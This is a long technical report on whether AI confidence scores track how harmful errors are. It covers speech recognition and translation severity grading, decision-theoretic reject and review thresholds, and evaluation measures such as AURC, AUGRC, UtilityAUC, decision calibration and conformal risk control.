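# Whether AI confidence scores separate harmful errors from harmless ones

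## What confidence scores measure and how severity is judged

A confidence score is a number that an AI system attaches to an output, and it should rise with the chance that the output is correct. Speech recognisers attach one to each word they transcribe, translation software can attach one to a sentence, and a language model can give one along with its answer. People use these scores to decide which outputs to trust, which to check by hand and which to throw away. An error's severity is separate from its likelihood, and is how bad the consequences would be if nobody caught the error. Most research on confidence scores has tested only whether they predict correctness.

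A one-word transcription error can be harmful or harmless. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz et al., 2025), a study of speech recognition in medical conversations, gives the example of "there is some extra bleeding" transcribed as "there isn't some extra bleeding". Its instructions to annotators also include a patient who answers a question about smoking with "um", transcribed as "ah". The first error would lead a clinician to believe the opposite of what the patient said, while the second loses nothing. Word error rate, the standard measure of transcription quality, divides the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words by the number of words spoken. It therefore rates the harmless error as worse than the harmful one, because one wrong word out of one is 100% and one out of five is 20%.

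### Where the scores come from

A recogniser or language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The simplest confidence score uses the probabilities of the tokens it produced. Multiplying them would give long outputs lower scores, so researchers usually take the geometric mean. For m tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives it as exp((ln p₁ + … + ln pₘ)/m). Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 score 0.6. Many studies instead report the average of the logarithms, called the log probability, which ranks outputs in the same order.

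A related measure uses the probabilities of all possible outputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, starts from predictive entropy, −Σ p ln p, which grows as the probability spreads over more alternatives. The entropy is 0.69 whether a recogniser is evenly split between "is" and "isn't" or between "um" and "ah". The formula uses only probabilities, so the result is the same even if the first choice determines whether a transcript says a patient is bleeding.

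Other scores come from running the system several times. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that answers a question ten times and gets a score of 0.6 because six of the answers agree. With free text, somebody also has to decide which answers count as the same, because a plain string comparison treats paraphrases as disagreement. Dropout is a variant that switches off random parts of the network on each run, and an ensemble compares several separately trained networks. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) lists both among the alternatives to the raw word probabilities of modern speech recognisers, which tend to be too high.

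Developers can also train a second network to predict whether the first one is right. In translation, the corresponding field is quality estimation, which means predicting how good a translation is without a human reference translation. An estimator trained on right-or-wrong labels learns to predict correctness. If the labels are human scores that deduct more for worse errors, the estimator's score also partly reflects severity, so a low score can mean either that the output is probably wrong or that it is seriously wrong.

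The last type of score is self-reported confidence, the figure a language model gives when prompted for one. Training can improve it. The same 2026 taxonomy describes an experiment that fine-tuned GPT-3 to add a probability to each answer, using its accuracy on groups of similar questions as the target. Without training, the figure can be close to useless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that are only prompted for a percentage give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right.

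Word-level confidence scores cannot flag omissions, because a word that is missing from the transcript has no score. Kuhn and colleagues had to leave 7,489 deleted words out of their 394,348 word pairs for this reason. That is under 2% of the pairs, but a single omission can change the meaning of a sentence. In another example from the annotation instructions of Ellis and colleagues, a patient says that an eye is "not painful, just a bit gritty" and the transcript keeps only "painful". The score for "painful" could still be high, because the recogniser may have identified that word correctly.

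### Calibration and ranking

Calibration, one of the two main ways researchers judge confidence scores, is the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. If a recogniser gives 100 words a score of 0.9 and 90 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 80 are right, the gap is 0.1. To calculate expected calibration error, researchers sort outputs into bins by score and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If the recogniser with the 0.1 gap also gives another 100 words a score of 0.6 and 60 of them are right, the second bin has no gap and the expected calibration error is 0.05.

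AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose three correct words score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two errors score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct word scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct word and an error, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Confidence scores can have a high AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving every score leaves the AUROC at 0.83 but makes the scores poorly calibrated. A system that is right 80% of the time and gives every output a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.

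Both measures also depend on how the researcher obtains the score. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open language models on four question sets and measured the token probabilities of the same answers in different contexts. When the answers followed only the question, the average score was 0.149 and the AUROC for correctness was 0.568. When they followed the prompt that had originally produced them, which also asked for a confidence figure, these rose to 0.732 and 0.757. The models' self-reported confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which is higher than that of the token probabilities in the first context and lower than in the second. The experiment tested only correctness, but there is little reason to expect a comparison of severe and mild errors to depend less on how the score is obtained.

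### Three questions about harm

Go back to the five words, and let the error that scored 0.7 be "isn't" and the one that scored 0.3 be "ah". The harmless error ranks below all three correct words, an AUROC of 1. The dangerous one ranks below only two of them, an AUROC of 0.67, and the system is more confident in it than in the harmless one. Now swap the two errors. The dangerous error becomes the easy one to spot, and the AUROC for correctness is 0.83 either way. A study that reports only that figure leaves three questions open:

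1. Among errors, do severe ones get lower confidence than mild ones?
2. Are severe errors as easy to separate from correct outputs as mild ones are?
3. Does confidence become useful for harm once someone adds a separate estimate of severity?

The comparison among errors matters to a reviewer who has time to check only ten of a hundred suspicious words and wants to start with the worst. Kuhn and colleagues describe the ideal threshold for highlighting words as one that leads users to major errors without distracting them with minor ones. Their scores, by definition, express only the probability that a word is right, so such a threshold would work only if major errors happened to score lower than minor ones.

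The comparison with correct outputs matters for selective prediction, which means releasing only the outputs whose score passes a threshold and withholding or reviewing the rest. Severe errors that score like correct outputs get released. A good overall AUROC is only weak evidence that a score avoids this problem, because it averages over all errors and severe ones may be rare. If one error in twenty is severe, a score could rank mild errors below correct outputs 87% of the time, do no better than chance on severe ones, and still have an overall AUROC of 0.85. A score can also separate severe errors from correct outputs without separating them from mild errors. For example, a score that gave every error 0.2 and every correct output 0.9 would catch all the severe errors but not help decide which errors to fix first.

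The third question depends on expected harm, which is the probability that an output is wrong multiplied by the average severity of the error if it is. Suppose a wrong drug dose has a severity of 25 and a wrong filler word has a severity of 1. A dose transcribed with a calibrated confidence of 0.98 has an expected harm of 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, while a filler word transcribed with a confidence of 0.7 has an expected harm of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. If only one can be checked, it should be the dose, even though the system is much more confident in it. This calculation needs a calibrated probability, whereas the first two questions need only a ranking. The two average confidence scores that Kim and Kang found for the same answers would give an estimated chance of error of 85% in one context and 27% in the other, so the estimated expected harm would also differ by a factor of about three.

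### How people grade severity

Answering these questions requires deciding which errors are severe. Translation researchers have the most developed system for this, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators mark each error and give it a type and a severity level. W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines the levels, from neutral to critical, by the error's effect on the usability of the text. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) uses only two levels. An error is minor if the style, grammar or word choice could be better, and major if it seriously changes the meaning, makes the text difficult to read or decreases its usability. The scheme has no separate level for critical errors, which here mainly means errors that change the meaning in a way that could cause harm, so a reversed safety warning and an unreadable sentence both count as major.

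Each level has a weight, which varies between evaluations. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to setting up an MQM evaluation, gives default multipliers of 0, 1, 5 and 25 for neutral, minor, major and "severe" errors. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) uses 1 and 5 for most minor and major errors, 0.1 for minor punctuation errors, and 25 only for gibberish.

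These weights measure translation quality, not harm. Kocmi and colleagues also asked annotators for an overall score from 0 to 100, and found that counting a major error as 4.8 minor ones matched those scores best, so the customary five-to-one ratio fairly describes how much worse a translation seems to a reader. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, consider two levels too coarse and use five, from debatable blemishes to critical errors. Their professional translators gave inconsistency an average severity of 4.5 and mistranslation 3.99, which is reasonable when judging translation quality but much less so when judging harm.

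Medical scales come closer to measuring harm. Ellis and colleagues asked clinicians whether an uncorrected transcript, read alone, would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. A score of 0 meant no change, 1 meant a change with minimal clinical impact, and 2 meant a change with significant impact. Transcribing a patient's "gritty" eye as "painful" scored 2. Recording that a social smoker vaped, when the patient didn't, scored 1.

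Hospitals that report medication errors often grade them by what actually happened. The scale in *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors* starts with circumstances that could cause an error, followed by errors that never reach the patient, and then increasing degrees of harm. A tenfold overdose that a nurse intercepts would rank near the bottom. In this report, the severity of that overdose is the harm it would have done if the nurse had not intercepted it.

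*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids absolute grades by using best-worst scaling. A language model sees four questions and picks the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. Those two choices settle five of the six possible pairings, and a statistical model combines thousands of overlapping choices into one scale. The comparisons determine only the ratios between harms, so Lei and colleagues chose the unit by setting the median harm at twice the value of a correct answer. The resulting harms run from 0.07 to about 105, a ratio of nearly 1,500 to 1, whereas MQM's default weights allow 25 to 1 between the worst errors and minor ones. One limitation is that the method assigns harm to the question rather than to the particular wrong answer, so a dose twice too high and a dose a hundred times too high count the same.

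### Why annotators disagree

Severity is hard to judge partly because it depends on the situation as well as the words. Transius, a translation research centre at the University of Geneva, notes in its grading scheme that a punctuation error can be critical in a sensitive passage and insignificant elsewhere. According to Lei and colleagues, a wrong answer causes harm only if the user receives it and acts on it, and the result then depends on what the user already knows, what alternatives exist, what safeguards the institution has, and whether anyone corrects the error in time. The transcript with "isn't" is a hazard if it is the only record, but only a nuisance if the doctor was on the call. Unless annotators are told which situation to assume, each will imagine their own.

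Researchers therefore specify the situation in advance. Ellis and colleagues assumed a clinician who has only the transcript, and Lei and colleagues assumed an ordinary adult who relies on the answer. This makes the labels more consistent, but the labels then depend on which reader was imagined.

The two clinicians in the transcription study, both ophthalmologists, still disagreed on some labels. They gave the same label to 79% of 298 utterances, and their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.54. Most of their disagreements were between "no impact" and "minimal impact", which matter somewhat less if the main concern is severe errors.

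The translation figures are worse. Kocmi and colleagues had annotators mark the same documents again two months later. The same annotator marked an overlapping error in 29.3% of cases, and an overlapping error with the same severity in 16.9%. So where the marks overlapped, the severity matched about 58% of the time. About two-thirds of all marks were minor and a third major, and labels assigned at random in those proportions would match about 56% of the time. This rough calculation suggests that the distinction between minor and major was barely reproducible. Some agreement statistics make this harder to see, such as the one in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), which gives half credit when two annotators mark the same characters but differ on severity.

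Annotators also differ on whether there is an error at all. Popov and colleagues re-annotated English–Russian translations from a large annual evaluation campaign, using the same Error Span Annotation protocol as the campaign. Their better-qualified annotators spent about two and a half minutes on each segment and found 1.68 major errors per segment, while the campaign's annotators spent 34 seconds and found 0.22. If the slower annotators are right, most of the major errors in the campaign's data are in text counted as correct, which would distort any answer to the second question.

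Noisy labels also make a confidence score look less informative about severity than it is. Suppose a score ranks severe errors below mild ones 70% of the time, the two kinds are equally common, and annotators mislabel one error in five at random. The measured AUROC drops from 0.70 to 0.62, and a small study could easily mistake that for no relationship. Collecting more judgements per item helps. Popov and colleagues found that scores varied less when they averaged three annotators per segment. Lei and colleagues collected comparisons from 25 students on 1,500 of their questions, and the human ranking moved closer to the one from language models as they pooled more of the students' choices.

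## When errors cost different amounts: the decision theory

Even if annotators agreed on how severe each error would be, someone would still have to combine their grades with the confidence scores to decide which outputs to release and which to check. In decision theory, this means expressing the severity of errors and the burden of checking as losses on the same scale, then choosing the action with the lowest expected loss. From this we can derive the exact conditions under which a confidence score can stand in for expected harm, but not whether real systems' scores meet those conditions.

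### Expected harm

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule that the best output is the one with the lowest expected cost. The expected cost of output i is Σ P(j) C(i, j), summed over every possible truth j, where P(j) is the probability that j is the truth and C(i, j) is the cost of giving i when the truth is j.

If a correct output costs nothing, only the wrong cases add to this sum. Their probabilities come to 1 − p, where p is the chance that the output is correct. Dividing the sum by 1 − p gives K, the average cost if the output is wrong, so the sum equals the expected harm defined earlier:

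H = (1 − p) × K.

K depends on what else could be true and what would happen in each case. A confidence score gives no information about K unless K happens to be related to p.

Suppose output A has a probability of being correct of p = 0.90 and would cause 1 unit of harm if wrong, while output B has p = 0.98 and would cause 100 units. A's expected harm is 0.10 × 1 = 0.1, and B's is 0.02 × 100 = 2.0. A reviewer who starts with the lowest confidence checks A first, although B has twenty times the expected harm.

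### When confidence gives the right order

A is five times as likely to be wrong as B, so ranking the two by confidence puts them in the right order as long as an error in B does less than five times as much harm as an error in A. In general, the ranking is right for a less confident output A and a more confident output B when K_B/K_A < (1 − p_A)/(1 − p_B), where K is the harm an error would do and p is the probability that the output is correct.

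If every error has the same average cost, the condition always holds and the two rankings are identical. Lei and colleagues, whose benchmark assigns a separate cost to each question, prove a version of this that also counts the benefit of correct answers. They also prove that if costs are unbounded, so is the loss from ranking by correctness alone.

The ranking by confidence can match the ranking by expected harm even when some errors are more harmful than others. The two match if the average harm of an error falls as confidence rises, because the least confident outputs are then both the most likely to be wrong and the most harmful if they are. They also match if average harm rises with confidence, as long as it rises more slowly than 1/(1 − p), where p is the confidence. Going from 0.90 to 0.98 confidence cuts the chance of error from 0.10 to 0.02, so if errors at 0.98 are five times as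 harmful on average, the expected harm is the same at both levels. If average harm rises more steeply than 1/(1 − p), the most confident outputs have the highest expected harm.

Real outputs will scatter around any such curve, and logarithms help show how much a loose tendency matters. Since ln H = ln(1 − p) + ln K, the ranking by expected harm depends on how widely each term varies and how the two are correlated. Suppose ln K has twice the standard deviation of ln(1 − p). If the two are uncorrelated, the correlation between ln(1 − p) and ln H is 1/√5, or about 0.45, so low confidence is a fairly weak sign of high expected harm. If the two have a correlation of −0.5, meaning that outputs whose errors would do more harm tend to have higher confidence, the correlation between ln(1 − p) and ln H falls to zero.

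Confidence scores could be lower or higher for harmful errors than for harmless ones. Drug names are rare words, which may be hard to recognise, so harmful errors in them could get low scores. But "is" and "isn't" are both common words, and a recogniser could easily give the wrong one a high score, even though the error reverses the sentence's meaning. Finding out which pattern holds requires comparing the scores with errors graded by harm.

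### Deciding what to check

Now suppose that checking an output adds a loss of 0.5 and always catches an error. B should be flagged because checking it avoids an expected harm of 2.0, but A should not, because checking it avoids only 0.1. The total expected loss is 2.1 if the reviewer checks neither output, 0.6 if they check only B, and 1.0 if they check both. A reviewer with time for one low-confidence output would check only A, which raises the total to 2.5 and is worse than no review.

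A check is worthwhile if the expected cost of an error, (1 − p)K, is greater than the review cost r, or equivalently if p < 1 − r/K. With r = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for an error cost of 1 and 0.995 for an error cost of 100. No single confidence threshold can flag B without also flagging A.

When all errors have the same cost, this is Chow's reject rule. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) minimised expected risk using a weight function that measured the consequences of the system's decisions. The weights were assigned in advance, so even in this early work, severity came from outside the recogniser. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then described the best way to trade errors against rejections, which are cases the system declines to classify.

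*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule in its modern form. A correct output has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, which is less than 0.5. If the most probable output has probability p of being correct, releasing it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should reject when p ≤ 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8.

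Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that this decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. They therefore build a classifier that learns only which side of the threshold an input falls on, without estimating p. This method requires a fixed c. If an error costs 4 and a rejection still costs 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.95, so the output at 0.88 needs checking and the one at 0.96 does not. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) states that Chow's single threshold applies when all errors cost the same and all rejections cost the same.

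### Choosing between two outputs

Elkan's cost-sensitive threshold covers the case where a system has to pick one of two outputs and the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let p be the probability that the first output is right. Choosing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, where a is the cost if it is wrong, and choosing the second has an expected cost of pb, where b is the cost if that one is wrong. The first is the better choice when

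p ≥ a/(a + b).

If correct outputs also have costs or benefits, the same formula works with a and b as the extra cost of each mistake compared with the correct choice. Perello Nieto derives this version step by step in *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making*.

For the patient with extra bleeding, suppose that wrongly writing "isn't" does 25 units of harm, because nobody follows up, and wrongly writing "is" does 1, because it leads to an unnecessary phone call. A recogniser that minimised expected harm would write "isn't" only if its probability was above 25/26, or about 0.96, so it would write "is" even if "isn't" had a probability of 0.90. This is correct decision theory, but it would fill transcripts with words that are probably wrong. It seems better to keep the more likely word and flag it.

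Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card transaction. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate transaction earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. These figures imply that the bank should refuse a $10 transaction if the probability of fraud is at least 40%, a $100 transaction at about 15%, and a $1,000 transaction at just under 4%. It should refuse some large transactions that are more than 95% likely to be legitimate.

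Unlike most users of confidence scores, the bank knows the amount at stake, because it is written on the transaction. A transcript has no field for what is at stake in an error. As Perello Nieto notes, the usual framework assumes that costs depend only on the predicted and true classes, so writing "15" for "50" would have the same cost in a drug dose as in a room number. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, describes work with Zadrozny on the harder case, where costs differ between examples and aren't known in advance. They learn two estimators, one for the probability and one for the cost.

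The costs also need a common baseline. Elkan criticises the costs in a widely used loan dataset, which are 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. Refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. The mistake doesn't change the decision rule, which is to lend if the chance of default is at most one in six, but it distorts the totals. If one bank has each of the four cases once and another makes four loans that are all repaid, the faulty costs put the difference between them at 6, when it should be 8. An evaluation that adds up the harm done by two AI systems could go wrong in the same way.

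### Same score, different danger

With more than two possible outputs, even a perfectly calibrated score can be the same for outputs with different expected harm. Suppose a recogniser writes "15 mg" with a confidence of 0.90 in three recordings. In the first, the remaining 0.10 is on "15 mgs", a harmless spelling variant, so the expected harm is 0. In the second, it is on "50 mg", which would cause a harm of 25, so the expected harm is 0.10 × 25 = 2.5. In the third, it is split evenly between the two alternatives, so the expected harm is 1.25. If review is worthwhile only when the expected harm exceeds 0.5, only the second and third outputs need checking.

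Neither calibration nor predictive entropy can distinguish the first two cases, because in both, 90% of the outputs would be right and the entropy is 0.33. Knowing that the word is a drug dose isn't enough either, since all three outputs are doses.

Calculating the expected harm requires the probability of every alternative and the harm each would cause. Recognisers and language models already compute these probabilities, but software that passes on only the top word and its score discards them. The probabilities also have to be accurate for every alternative, which is a stronger requirement than calibration of the top score. If the true chance of "50 mg" were 0.02 and the other 0.08 belonged to the spelling variant, the expected harm would be 0.5 instead of 2.5, but the top score would still be perfectly calibrated. Some researchers have proposed intermediate standards that require calibration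 only for particular decisions.

Using the full distribution can change which output is best. Perello Nieto gives an example in which three classes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Under the example's costs, choosing the most probable class has an expected cost of 27, while choosing the third has an expected cost of −15, a net gain.

### Answering or refusing

A language model often has the option of declining to answer. *UtilityBench* gives a recent form of the rule for this case. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs L, and refusing a question that has an answer costs C. If the candidate answer is correct with probability p, giving it has an expected value of p − (1 − p)L, while refusing has a value of −C. Answering is at least as good when

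p − (1 − p)L ≥ −C,

which rearranges to

p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L).

With C = 2, answering a question with L = 5 requires a confidence of at least 3/6 = 0.50, and answering one with L = 50 requires at least 48/51, or about 0.94. A model with a confidence of 0.80 in both answers should give the first and withhold the second.

This is Chow's rule in different units. Compared with a correct answer, a refusal loses 1 + C and an error loses 1 + L, so Chow's rejection cost c becomes (1 + C)/(1 + L). Unlike in the standard version, c varies from question to question. It can be so large that the model should answer at any confidence level, because the threshold is zero or below whenever L is no higher than C. With C = 2, this includes questions at the benchmark's median L, which is also 2. For the most harmful question in the benchmark, where L is about 105, the threshold is 0.97.

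These thresholds depend heavily on C, the refusal cost. If C is zero, the threshold for L = 5 rises from 0.50 to 0.83, and the one for L = 50 from 0.94 to 0.98. Lei and colleagues justify the refusal cost by imagining a limited budget for follow-up requests, such as calls to customer support, where each unnecessary refusal uses up one unit. C is then the value of room for one more refusal, so an organisation with plenty of support staff should set it lower than one with few.

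Checking, unlike refusing, keeps the benefit of a correct answer. With L = 100 and C = 2, the threshold for answering rather than refusing is about 0.970, so output B, at 0.98, should be given if refusing is the only alternative. But if a check costs 0.5, B should be checked.

For the same reason, expected harm alone is not enough to decide which answers to release. Lei and colleagues compare an answer that has a 10% chance of being right and does 0.1 units of harm if wrong with one that has a 90% chance of being right and does 1 unit of harm if wrong. The first has slightly less expected harm, 0.09 against 0.10. But if a right answer is worth 1, the first has an expected value of only 0.01, compared with 0.80 for the second.

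### When the probabilities are wrong

All these rules treat p as the true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that Chow's rule may no longer give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are only estimates. The problem is worse when errors are more harmful. If B is actually right 95% of the time instead of 98%, its expected harm is 5 instead of 2, even though a calibration gap of 0.03 would look small in most evaluations.

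As a remedy, Fumera and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each class. They tested this with two classifiers that sorted 10,944 pixels into five kinds of land cover, such as potatoes and bare soil. The pixels came from aerial and radar-type images of farmland near the English village of Feltwell. For the same share of rejected pixels, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one. They tuned both methods on the test data, which weakens this evidence because five thresholds can fit that data more closely than one. The experiment also counted all errors equally, so it didn't measure harm. But separate thresholds could account for some errors being more harmful than others, for example with a higher threshold for drug names than for filler words.

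For classifiers that rank examples well but give probabilities that are too extreme, Elkan suggests a related fix: finding the best threshold by experiment. This works well if every error has the same cost, because only one threshold is needed. If costs vary, each cost level needs its own threshold, and the highest thresholds are the hardest to set. For example, an error cost of 100 and a review cost of 0.5 put the threshold at 0.995, and a thousand outputs near that threshold would contain only about five errors from which to estimate it.

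## Measures and guarantees that count consequences

Most evaluations of confidence scores report calibration error, AUROC for correctness, or the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To calculate AURC, researchers sort the outputs from most to least confident, add them one at a time, and compute the error rate among those included so far. AURC is the average of those error rates, so lower is better. All three measures use only each output's score and whether it is right, so none depends on which errors are harmful.

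Suppose two speech recognisers transcribe the same six phrases and make the same two mistakes. Both write "ah" for "um", a mistake with a harm score of 1, and "50 mg" for "15 mg", a mistake with a harm score of 25. They differ only in the confidence scores they give these mistakes.

| Confidence | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | correct | correct |
| 0.90 | correct | correct |
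| 0.80 | "ah" for "um" (cost 1) | "50 mg" for "15 mg" (cost 25) |
| 0.70 | correct | correct |
| 0.60 | correct | correct |
| 0.30 | "50 mg" for "15 mg" (cost 25) | "ah" for "um" (cost 1) |

Both recognisers are right four times out of six. Releasing their outputs in order of confidence, highest first, gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/3, so both have an AURC of 0.19. They also have the same AUROC, 0.75, and the same calibration error. But a hospital that releases every phrase scoring at least 0.5 gets the harmless mistake from A and the wrong dose from B. Lei and colleagues prove that swapping a less harmful error with a more harmful one in this way never changes accuracy or AURC.

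### Testing severe and mild errors separately

The most direct way to test whether severe errors get lower confidence than mild ones is to rank only the errors, once by confidence and once by severity, and correlate the two rankings. A correlation of −1 means confidence always falls as severity rises, and 0 means the two are unrelated. If annotators used only two severity levels, the AUROC for severe against mild errors gives the same information.

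Researchers need two AUROCs to tell whether a confidence score separates severe errors from correct outputs as well as it separates mild ones. Each AUROC compares one kind of error with the same correct outputs. For recogniser A, the AUROC is 1 for the wrong dose and 0.5 for the filler word, and for B these values are reversed. The usual AUROC is the average of the two, 0.75 for both recognisers. The AUROC for severe errors isn't enough by itself, because a value of 0.7 could just mean that the score is poor at finding errors of any kind.

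These tests can be misleading if severe errors mostly occur in one kind of output. Suppose a recogniser gives equally low scores to correct and wrong drug names. Wrong drug names would then rank below most correct words, so severe errors would look easy to find, but a reviewer would still have to check every drug name. Comparing wrong drug names only with correct drug names avoids this problem.

Small samples are another difficulty. Suppose a score is no better than guessing at finding severe errors, and a study has thousands of correct outputs but only 20 severe errors. In 95% of such studies, the measured AUROC would fall between about 0.37 and 0.63.

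### AUGRC and UtilityAUC

Other measures combine costs and confidence in a single figure for the whole system. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). At each threshold, AURC divides the number of released errors by the number of released outputs. AUGRC divides by the number of all outputs, including withheld ones:

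generalized risk = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ, summed over the released outputs,

where N is the total number of outputs and ℓᵢ is the loss from output i. AUGRC is the average of this risk over all levels of coverage.

The different denominator matters because AURC weights very confident errors heavily. If the first output released is wrong, the error rate starts at 100%. In a list of 1,000 outputs, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to AURC as one in the middle, but only twice as much to AUGRC. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scoring methods on six image datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of them. On one dataset in their study, the most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled images, so AURC may amplify labelling mistakes.

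That comparison treated all errors alike, but ℓ can be any loss, including a severity cost. If every error counts as 1, AUGRC is 0.11 for both recognisers in the table. With costs of 1 and 25, it is 0.44 for A and 2.44 for B.

AUGRC also falls if a system makes fewer severe errors, so a low value isn't evidence that confidence is related to severity. One way to separate the two effects is to reassign the costs at random among the same errors many times and average the resulting AUGRC values. The average is 1.44 for the two recognisers, so A is better than chance and B is worse.

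UtilityAUC, the measure that Lei and colleagues designed for their benchmark, also counts the benefit of right answers and the cost of unnecessary refusals. Refusing a question that has no answer earns 1, the same as a right answer. Lei and colleagues keep the most confident share τ of a model's responses, replace the rest with refusals, and calculate the average utility U(τ). They then take the area A under this curve from τ = 0 to τ = 1 and rescale it:

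UtilityAUC = (A − A⁻)/(A⁺ − A⁻).

A⁺ is the area for a system that gets everything right. A⁻ is the area for one that has the worst possible outcome on every question and is most confident where the losses are greatest. Suppose the loss is 2 for an unnecessary refusal and would have been 1 for an error in any of the four correct phrases. Recogniser A then has a UtilityAUC of 0.89, and B has 0.49.

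AURC and UtilityAUC can also rank systems differently. Suppose one recogniser's only error is the wrong dose, ranked last by confidence, and another's only error is the filler word, ranked third. The first has the better AURC, 0.03 against 0.16, but the second has the better UtilityAUC.

UtilityAUC measures more than harm, because a model can raise it by being more confident in errors that are less bad than a refusal. That is reasonable if refusing really is worse than making those errors. But researchers who want to know whether confidence reflects severity still need the separate tests for severe and mild errors.

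### Calibration for a particular decision

Estimates of expected harm depend on accurate probabilities, but errors in those probabilities matter only if they could change a decision. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) gives an example in which the true probability is 0.2 when the prediction is 0.4, and 0.8 when the prediction is 0.6. The calibration error is 0.2. This doesn't affect someone who acts whenever the probability is above 0.5, because every prediction is on the correct side of that threshold. But someone who acts only above 0.7 does worse, because they ignore predictions of 0.6 when the true probability is 0.8.

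*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) defines calibration decision loss as the most that any user could lose on average by trusting the predictions, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For a user whose payoffs span 100 units, a value of 0.01 could mean losing an average of one unit per decision.

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, study software that allows an input if a model's score for how likely it is to be harmful falls below a threshold. They show that the share of allowed inputs that are harmful equals the average score of those inputs plus the average amount by which the scores understate the true probability. So only calibration below the threshold matters for this share, and it can be much worse than overall calibration. If a tenth of inputs fall below the threshold, an overall calibration error of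 0.02 could mean an error of 0.2 among them.

Messoudi and Mansar tested this on six datasets for content moderation, safety and document search. Simple ways of choosing the threshold exceeded the target risk in roughly half of the settings, compared with 7.8% for Learn Then Test, which accepts a threshold only if held-out data give strong statistical evidence that it meets the target. In these experiments, missing a harmful input counted as worse than blocking a harmless one, but all missed harmful inputs counted equally.

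Outputs with more than two possible truths need a stronger standard. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call a predictor decision-calibrated for a set of losses if the predicted average loss matches the real one:

average of Σ p(y) ℓ(y, a) = average of ℓ(y*, a).

Here p(y) is the predicted probability that y is the truth, y* is the actual truth, a is the user's action, and ℓ is the user's loss. The equation must hold for every loss in the set and every decision rule that is optimal for one of them. A user with a known loss can then calculate in advance how much harm to expect, and can't do better by following the decision rule for a different loss in the set.

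The earlier recogniser that gave "50 mg" too high a probability fails this test, even though its top score was perfectly calibrated.

Zhao and colleagues prove that ordinary calibration of the top score is enough only for users who lose the same amount from every wrong label and a fixed amount from answering "I don't know". Calibrating the whole distribution would be enough for any loss, but the data required grow exponentially with the number of classes. Decision calibration needs far less data if users choose between a limited number of actions, such as releasing, checking or withholding. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) shows that when there are only two classes, ordinary calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for errors that cause different losses.

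Decision calibration, like the framework Perello Nieto describes, assumes that the loss depends only on the truth and the action, not directly on the input. Its guarantees also hold only on average over many cases, so a user can't rely on the predicted loss for an individual patient.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control limits the average loss without requiring calibrated scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, present it for any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. For selective prediction with severity costs, it works like this:

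1. Choose a loss with a known maximum B. Here, a released error has its severity cost as its loss, and a correct or withheld output has a loss of 0.
2. Collect n outputs that played no part in building the system, and have annotators mark the errors and their costs.
3. For each threshold, add up the losses of the outputs it would release. Add B for the next output, whose loss nobody knows yet, and divide by n + 1.
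4. Use the lowest threshold for which the result is at most the target α. If there isn't one, withhold everything.

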